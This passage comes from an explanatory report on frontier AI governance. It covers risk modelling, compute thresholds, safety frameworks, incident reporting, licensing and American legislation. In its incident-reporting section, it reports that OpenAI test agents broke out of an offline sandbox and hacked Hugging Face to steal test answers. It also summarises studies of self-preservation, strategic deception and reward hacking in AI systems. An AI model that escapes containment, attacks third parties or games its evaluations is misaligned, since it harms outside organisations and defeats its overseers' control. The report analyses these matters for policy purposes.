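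These results suggest that a race can make even well-informed people careless, as the theoretical models predict. But the designers built a race into the game, and to shock the players they made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, though they later found that the faster pace was the more accurate forecast. The three facilitators also helped design the game, decided what players' actions achieved, and co-wrote the paper. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

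Another limitation is that most players were young, educated people from Europe and North America, and all five conference games were played at events of the effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. The facilitators report that players portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States. This reflects how mostly Western players imagine Chinese leaders and is weak evidence of how those leaders would act. A game can reveal a move that planners hadn't considered, but how often the move occurs in 43 games is no guide to its probability in the world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising mainly for teaching, and it suits that purpose better than forecasting.

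### Quantitative risk models

Some laws and codes now call for something closer to a forecast from companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but it doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what it means.

One method starts with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a power company. Analysts estimate how many groups try this each year, the chance that an attacker gets through each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They take starting values from historical data where they can. Experts then look at an AI model's test results and estimate how much the model would change each number. Because the experts give ranges, a computer repeats the calculation many times with different values and produces a range of possible losses.

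A small example shows the arithmetic. All the numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of breaking into the network | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then avoiding detection | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then causing damage | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.4 | 5 |
| Damage per successful attack | $50 million | $50 million |
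| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $250 million |

AI doubles the number of attempts and makes each one about six times as likely to succeed, so expected damage rises 12.5-fold. Halving the chance of any one step would halve the expected damage, so defenders can look for the step that is easiest to block.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose the experts don't know whether the AI model is good at this kind of work, and think it equally likely to give attackers a 0.9 chance at every step or a 0.1 chance at every step. The average for each step is still 0.5, but the chance of getting through all three is the average of 0.729 and 0.001, or 0.365, and expected damage rises from $250 million to $730 million. Jackson and colleagues think such links between steps are common, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping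 it escape detection. Most current risk models omit these links, partly because the work grows quickly as quantities are added. Five quantities have 10 possible pairwise links, and 10 quantities have 45.

The workshop identified other gaps. Analysts can model only a few of the possible scenarios, so their totals may be closer to a minimum than a best estimate. A minimum can help a government choose between defences, but it can't show that an AI system is safe. Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

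The inputs are weak too. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, can show that a model has a skill but not how often criminals would succeed with it. Few people know enough about both AI and, say, biological weapons to estimate that. Some teams have therefore tried using language models as simulated experts, but that means relying on AI to judge how dangerous AI is. The starting values, which come from attacks carried out without AI, will also get harder to find because those attacks are becoming harder to identify.

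The biggest gap in these methods is that researchers can't validate their risk models against past events, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records. There are no records of AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can still test individual steps in the path to a catastrophe, for instance with a trial that measures how much an AI model helps novice hackers. They can also compare several risk models. Two may give very different damage estimates and still show the same defence to be most helpful. That match is reassuring only if the models don't rely on the same experts and assumptions.

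### Scoring policies

Policy scoring compares the texts of laws and proposals. It is separate from the scorecards that grade companies on their safety promises. Carvão and colleagues built a tool that scores documents on five themes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The themes contain 31 weighted items in total. The tool cuts a document into overlapping 200-word passages, represents the meaning of each passage and item as numbers, and finds the passage closest to each item. The team developed it with 91 model policies and tested it on 883 American government documents. On a scale from 0 to 100, the EU's AI Act scores 61 for safety and security and 53 for national security.

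These scores measure how closely a document's language matches a theme, not whether the policy would work. The tool can't distinguish a clause that requires safety tests from one that exempts companies from them. It also may not separate the themes well. The 20 documents the team chose as models of safety and security policy scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety and security (53.3). Carvão and colleagues see this overlap as a real feature of AI policy, since protecting systems from cyberattack serves both purposes, but they also acknowledge that the underlying technique can compress scores into a narrow range.

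The tool makes its team's value judgements visible. The team chose its five themes from a list of ten, leaving out labour, copyright and elections, among others. Within safety and security, testing has a weight of 25 percent and whistleblower protection 10 percent. Suppose one bill scores 80 for testing and 40 for whistleblower protection, another scores 60 and 80, and the two score the same on everything else. With the team's weights, the first bill leads by one point. If the combined 35 percent were split equally between the two items, the second would lead by 3.5 points.

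Researchers can't derive the right weights from facts about AI. Model policies contained relatively little about incident reporting, for example, but the interviewees thought it important, so the team made what it called "a judgment call" on its weight. Carvão and colleagues published their weights and code so that people with other priorities can change them. Two analysts who disagree about a bill could use the tool to find out whether they read it differently or want different things from it.

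### Arguing about events that have not happened

None of these methods can draw on a record of the catastrophes that most worry researchers. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) deal with this by studying the components of one such catastrophe, in which an AI system seeks power and resists human correction. From published accounts of how this could happen, they listed eight properties that would contribute to it, then examined 19 studies that had tested AI systems for these properties.

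Three of the researchers marked each study on whether its test measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. If a study failed on any of these, they labelled its evidence "speculative". Otherwise, they rated the property "plausible" or "implausible" depending on what the study had found, adding "weakly" if the marks were mostly middling and "highly" if they were mostly good. The team then combined the studies of each property and checked how stricter or more lenient marking would change the results.

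| Property | Studies | Judgement | Stricter marking | More lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself to other computers) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that fits the training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
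| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when it is being tested) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
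| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" is a rating of the evidence, not of how likely the danger is. In one study of self-preservation, for example, researchers put models in a crisis where they could keep pursuing their goal only by causing harm. The models may have been solving the problem in front of them, or playing a role, without any general tendency to resist shutdown. No study scored well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Only one scored well enough for a "highly" rating, and it found evidence against situational awareness.

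Uuk and colleagues then argue from precaution. Losing control of AI could be irreversible, while weak evidence can often be improved, so governments should pay for more realistic tests, incident reporting and independent evaluators. This modest conclusion requires only that the risk is not negligible. They also say that the weak results don't refute the theoretical case for loss of control, because the dangerous behaviour might appear only in more capable systems. That is true, but it makes the theory hard to test. People who rely on the theory should say in advance what result would make them less worried. A realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might also be too risky to run.

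Some scientists think the field is too quick to see danger. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Christopher Summerfield and others compare research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s and warn against reading human-like strategy into behaviour without proper controls. The choice of studies could add to this problem, because the reviewers selected them partly for their influence, and striking demonstrations of bad behaviour attract more attention than tests that find nothing. The reviewers reply that even a sample skewed towards finding danger produced only weak evidence. That supports their description of the evidence as weak, but it also gives readers less reason to trust that the evidence points towards danger for most of the properties.

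The review came out in 2026 but covers AI systems only up to mid-2025, so it provides little direct evidence about the models in use at the time. Its marking rules are public, and other researchers can apply them to newer studies.

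## What do governance researchers propose, and how would it work?

Governance researchers have proposed rules despite weak evidence about catastrophes, and governments have already adopted some of them. Five instruments come up repeatedly. Compute thresholds determine which models a rule covers. Frontier safety frameworks and licences govern what a developer does before it releases a model. Incident reporting starts when something goes wrong, and liability makes a developer pay for any resulting harm.

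### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the main arguments for using one. Developers can estimate the computation before training starts, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Training a cutting-edge model also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small companies and academics.

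The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a simple estimate for large language models:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which is where the 6 comes from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

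6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but about a third of California's 10^26. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

Developers can also multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. By this method, the example would use 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 53 days at half their peak speed. An inspector who doubted the developer's figure could compare it with the data centre's records.

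*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) collects figures for some well-known models. The research group Epoch AI estimated the two GPT figures, and the developers reported the other two.

| Model | Training operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Worked example | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
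| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025 falls below California's threshold for a frontier model.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins. The law then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", so the developer has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market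 and fine a developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

One objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. If the amount they need halved every year, a model as capable as the one in the worked example would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations after one year and 0.9 × 10^25 after two. The second figure is below the EU threshold, even though the model would be just as dangerous. Regulators can respond by changing the threshold. The Commission has the power to do this, and California reviews its definition every year.

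Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger would have to keep lowering it, and would cover more small developers each time. Covering only the most advanced models would instead require raising it as those models grow. The EU's definition refers to the most advanced models, so the level of ability a model needs to be covered rises over time.

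Another objection concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training computation. At that ratio, training a student of the model in the worked example would take only about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. DistilBERT is a small model from 2019, and frontier models may not compress as well. The EU's guidelines explicitly exclude the computation used to train the teacher. Counting it would put capable students over the threshold, but also many small and fairly harmless models.

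The third objection is that developers increasingly improve models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which was probably built by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions and o1 scored 77 percent, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computation used for pretraining. In the worked example, another tenth would raise the total only from 3.6 × 10^25 to about 4.0 × 10^25. A model can also improve after release if it spends more computation on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold creates duties based on that computation.

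Changing the threshold won't fix this, because an operation used for reasoning training can add far more ability than one used for pretraining. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats distillation, fine-tuning and heavy computation after release as loopholes that lawmakers should close one by one. Epoch AI suggests combining thresholds with tests of ability, or regulating whole companies instead of single models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports thresholds, but only as an "initial filter" to pick out models for a closer look.

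Critics disagree about whether even that is worthwhile. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts a threshold as a way to get the leading companies to tell the government about their plans, but not as a basis for costly rules. That position seems better, because a threshold that misses some models is still useful if it only decides who has to send in a report, but the mistakes matter much more if it decides who may release a model.

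### Frontier safety frameworks

The requirements in a frontier safety framework depend on what a model can do, regardless of how much computation went into it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

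OpenAI's policy on biological and chemical weapons shows how a framework is supposed to work. The company first describes how a model could cause severe harm and sets a capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI then tests its models in ways meant to bring out their full abilities, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe.

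If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must protect it from theft during development and must not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards even if it has no plans to release the model. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company has to decide whether to pause.

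Many of the policies leave out at least one of these steps:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Tests designed to bring out full ability | 7 |
| Stated timing of tests | 9 |
| Protection of the model from theft | 11 |
| Safeguards on the model's use | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Only six companies have all seven elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI have conditions for halting release but not development. This gap is serious if a model could do harm inside the company or if someone could steal it before release.

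Policies that contain the same elements can still differ a lot. Meta's threshold is whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. On a natural reading, a model might not reach that threshold if a competitor had already released one that was just as helpful to attackers. OpenAI's threshold doesn't depend on competitors' releases, because it compares each model with the tools of 2021. Companies can also rewrite their thresholds, and all twelve policies provide for updates. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1.

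Ziosi and colleagues argue that such practices often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it. Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. A capability threshold describes only what a model could help someone do. Two companies could agree that a model has reached a threshold and still disagree about whether releasing it is acceptable, because neither has said what chance of disaster it would tolerate. Defenders could reply that nobody can yet estimate that chance reliably, but a company can at least test what a model can do.

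If a large developer fails to publish or follow the framework that SB 53 requires, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for a frontier developer. The law lets each company set its own thresholds, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict one. The EU's code of practice is more demanding, because companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Their frameworks are therefore supposed to say what they will do about abilities that their models don't have yet. Whether companies follow their frameworks depends partly on whether outsiders can check.

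### Incident reporting

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between three activities that people often confuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

- **Information sharing** is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among companies, researchers and governments. For example, a company might warn others about a new way to get round a model's safeguards.
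- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets a set definition.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, which the affected company usually leads.

Mixing them up can make all three less effective. If telling competitors about a near miss also creates a legal duty to report it, companies will share less. A government that receives a report may have nobody who can act on it.

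Governments are supposed to learn from incident reports about dangers that only the companies can see. In California, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Companies that sign the EU's code have 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that they must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

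In July 2026 an incident at OpenAI exposed gaps in these rules. The company was testing how well agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some safeguards and confined the agents to a test environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

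OpenAI may not have been legally required to report this, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual injury, death or very large damage. The fourth applies only if the incident meets three conditions together:

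- **The model deceived its developer to get round its controls.** This is unclear, because the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task.
- **This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.** This is arguably true, since the test was meant to measure hacking skills in a closed environment.
- **The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.** This is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

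Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't judge these conditions without the kind of investigation a report is meant to start. The European rules may have missed the incident because the duty to report there begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model. A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a separate case in which outside researchers discovered what OpenAI's agents had done before the company or the EU's AI Office did.

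Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even if nobody is harmed and the model is unreleased. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice first and a full report once it has dealt with the problem. The Frontier Model Forum warns against definitions this broad, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. It would keep the sharing of most near misses voluntary.

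The Forum's members have an interest in a narrow definition because they would have to file the reports, but too many reports could indeed overwhelm a small agency. The Hugging Face case still supports a broader rule. A sensible definition would include an AI system that breaks out of a test and attacks another company, and such events are probably too rare for short notices about them to overwhelm anyone. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

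### Licensing and pre-release approval

Licensing would require a developer whose model crosses a compute or capability threshold to get a regulator's permission before releasing it. Under the rules described so far, by contrast, a developer can usually release a model unless someone finds a reason to stop it. To get a licence, the developer would submit its test results and safety plans. The regulator could attach conditions, such as stronger security, and withdraw the licence if the developer broke them. Releasing such a model without a licence would be an offence even if the model did no harm.

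*Advanced AI Governance* lists licensing among the field's main proposals. Supporters like licensing because the developer has to show that its model is safe, so the public doesn't have to wait for evidence of harm. In May 2023, Sam Altman told the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

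In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan argued that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective. They expected the cost of building capable models to fall until a regulator could no longer stop people from building them without a licence, and they thought licensing would meanwhile concentrate the market in a few companies. Their first point depends on the threshold for requiring a licence. Licensing could still delay the most expensive models, which only a few companies can build, but it would do little about cheaper models that reach the same abilities a few years later.

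A licensing agency would also have to decide what counts as proof of safety. Drug regulators can require clinical trials, but no comparable test shows that a frontier model is safe. An agency might never approve anything if it demanded real proof, but accepting weak proof would make unsafe models look officially safe. A licence to release a model would also have come too late to stop the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, which were still in internal testing. To prevent such an incident, the regulator would have to approve training or internal use as well.

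No American law requires a licence for a frontier model, although the federal government has intervened over one model, Anthropic's Mythos. The EU has no general approval step either, and developers only have to notify the Commission. China comes closest to a licensing system. Companies there must pass a security assessment and register many public AI services before launch, but the review mostly covers content the government wants to control.

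### Liability for harm

Under liability law, the victims of an accident can sue the developer, and a court can make the company hand over internal documents and pay for the damage. No regulator has to approve anything in advance. Under a negligence rule, the victims must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they only have to show that its AI system caused the harm. One advantage of strict liability for a new technology is that judges don't have to decide which precautions were reasonable. Developers know more about precautions than courts do, and strict liability would give them a reason to find the cheapest ones that work.

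Lawsuits can't make a company pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a careless practice causes 1,000 small accidents for every $5 trillion disaster. A court that added $5 billion to the damages for each small accident would charge the company for the whole risk before the disaster happened.

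The calculation depends on the ratio of small accidents to disasters, and nobody has the records to estimate it. The proposal also works only if small accidents come before a disaster. If a model behaved well until it was powerful enough to seize control, the courts would have no earlier accident to punish.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This would give companies a clear standard to meet, but it would also remove a reason to do more than the standard requires.

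In the United States, victims mostly have to rely on ordinary state law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the final version of SB 53 dropped liability provisions, so its fines punish companies that break its disclosure and safety duties but do not compensate anyone. The EU is going further for consumers. Its revised directive on defective products lets people claim for injuries caused by faulty software without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026.

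### Precise rules and lasting rules

Each of these instruments involves a trade-off between being easy to enforce and staying relevant as technology changes. A rule is easy to enforce if everyone can tell whether a company has broken it, as with a threshold of "more than 10^25 operations". But precise rules refer to current technology, and if training methods change, the number may no longer indicate how dangerous a model is. Terms such as "deception" and "catastrophic risk" will stay relevant for longer, but companies and regulators can argue for months about whether they apply, as the Hugging Face case shows.

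Legislators can get some of both by putting the goal in the law and letting an agency fill in the details. The EU does this with its compute threshold, which settles most cases quickly. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it. Arnold and Llerena want American agencies to have similar powers over incident reports. The AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

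The right balance also depends on how heavily a rule burdens the companies it covers. Arnold and Llerena would use broad definitions for light duties, such as a short report, and narrow ones for heavier duties. A broad definition does little damage if the worst result of a mistake is an unnecessary report. A regulator that can block a model needs a clearer basis for its decision, and enough experts to defend that decision against a company that knows the model much better. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

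## How does a proposal become law?

A few proposals from AI governance research have become American law, though most were weaker by the time they passed. In the best-documented case, California's governor vetoed one bill, asked experts for advice and signed a milder bill a year later. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, but the federal government had used other powers to control the release of at least three frontier models.

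### The bill California vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that it would also have covered modified versions on which another company had spent at least $10 million. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have sued them over harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have needed a way to turn off any model they controlled.

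The idea of a compute threshold came from researchers, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the figure of 10^26. Advocates helped turn such ideas into a bill. In California, outside groups can co-sponsor legislation, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. A California State Senate press release lists Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research nonprofit, among the bill's co-sponsors.

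In August 2024, after requests from Anthropic and others, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models from the bill and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, still opposed the bill, but the legislature passed it that month, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

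Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) warns that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that a state has to make developers build these systems safely, because if it only restricts what people do with them afterwards, it cannot enforce those restrictions.

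Newsom had identified a real weakness of compute thresholds, but it probably wasn't the main obstacle, because the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26. That law left out the parts of the earlier bill that exposed companies to the greatest costs.

### The working group and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise the state. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the work. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June, after taking public comments on a draft. The report looks for lessons in the history of the internet, consumer products and energy. One example is tobacco, because cigarette makers knew about the dangers of smoking long before they admitted them. The group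 recommended more public transparency, assessment by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

Wiener had begun 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which focused on protecting whistleblowers and planning a public computing cluster. In July he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, which his office credited to the working group's recommendations. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

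| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and send it to the attorney general | Publish it and follow it |
| Outside assessment | Yearly audit | Disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Ability to shut down models | Required | Not required |
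| Penalties | Lawsuits over harm or imminent threats | Up to $1 million for each violation of the law's duties |

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must review their frameworks every year and, before releasing a new frontier model, publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law forbids retaliation against employees who report a serious danger, but this protection mostly covers those whose job is to manage safety.

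### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, traces the law's design to the California report. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to choose their own safety practices as long as they disclose those practices and the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then check what the companies say.

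California's law addresses the evidence dilemma of whether to act early or wait for proof. It is fairly light and makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. The state will have imposed little burden if the risks turn out to be small, and it will have a record of what companies promised and what went wrong if they turn out to be large.

This works only if the important information reaches the state and someone can check it. SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. It gives no state agency a mandate to test models and doesn't require companies to hire outside assessors. OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, even though the law was meant to collect that kind of evidence. A government also can't keep gathering evidence indefinitely if AI is improving quickly.

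Singer and colleagues want to help officials with choices that the law leaves open, such as which companies it covers, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. These choices could matter as much as the law's text. If officials accept a vague framework, other companies will have little reason to write a precise one. The Carnegie report also calls for more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research.

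New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The original bill banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois then adopted a similar framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers write and publish safety frameworks, which is also part of the EU's code of practice. There was much less agreement on what developers should be forbidden to do.

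### Licensing by executive action

The federal government moved much faster in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, then design a process for developers to ask voluntarily whether an unreleased model was covered. The order borrows the researchers' idea of a capability threshold, but nobody outside the process can check where the threshold is.

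The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security noted that the president would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create a licensing system lawfully. Soon afterwards, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls under an existing statute to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

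Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed under pressure from the administration to release GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default".

Critics with very different politics described the result as a form of licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto licensing regime, as did the liberal Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise". An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, used the phrase "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in its title.

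A licensing law would normally specify what developers have to prove. According to Cato, officials justified the controls on Anthropic with verbal evidence and reported no expert evaluation. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with the government and received assurances that it was safe. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. That month the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced that he and four other Democratic senators had written to the administration about its opaque standards.

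The administration acted against Anthropic ten days after the order, while California took almost twenty months to get from SB 1047's introduction to SB 53. But California's slower process produced a public text that companies can plan around and researchers can criticise. Another administration could also drop the executive system or use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

### The federal bills of December 2026

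In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted, or overridden, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for a period of three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft also included a voluntary federal testing programme and a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought preemption made it harmful overall.

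Seven weeks later the two representatives introduced the part on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* lists some of the changes from the draft, including a public registry and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, down from 15 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again uses 10^26 operations in its definition of a frontier model. A new under secretary of commerce would do much of the work, including licensing private "independent verification organizations" to check developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

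In September, a Senate draft revived preemption, combining an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic was also circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later.

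By early December, Congress had three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
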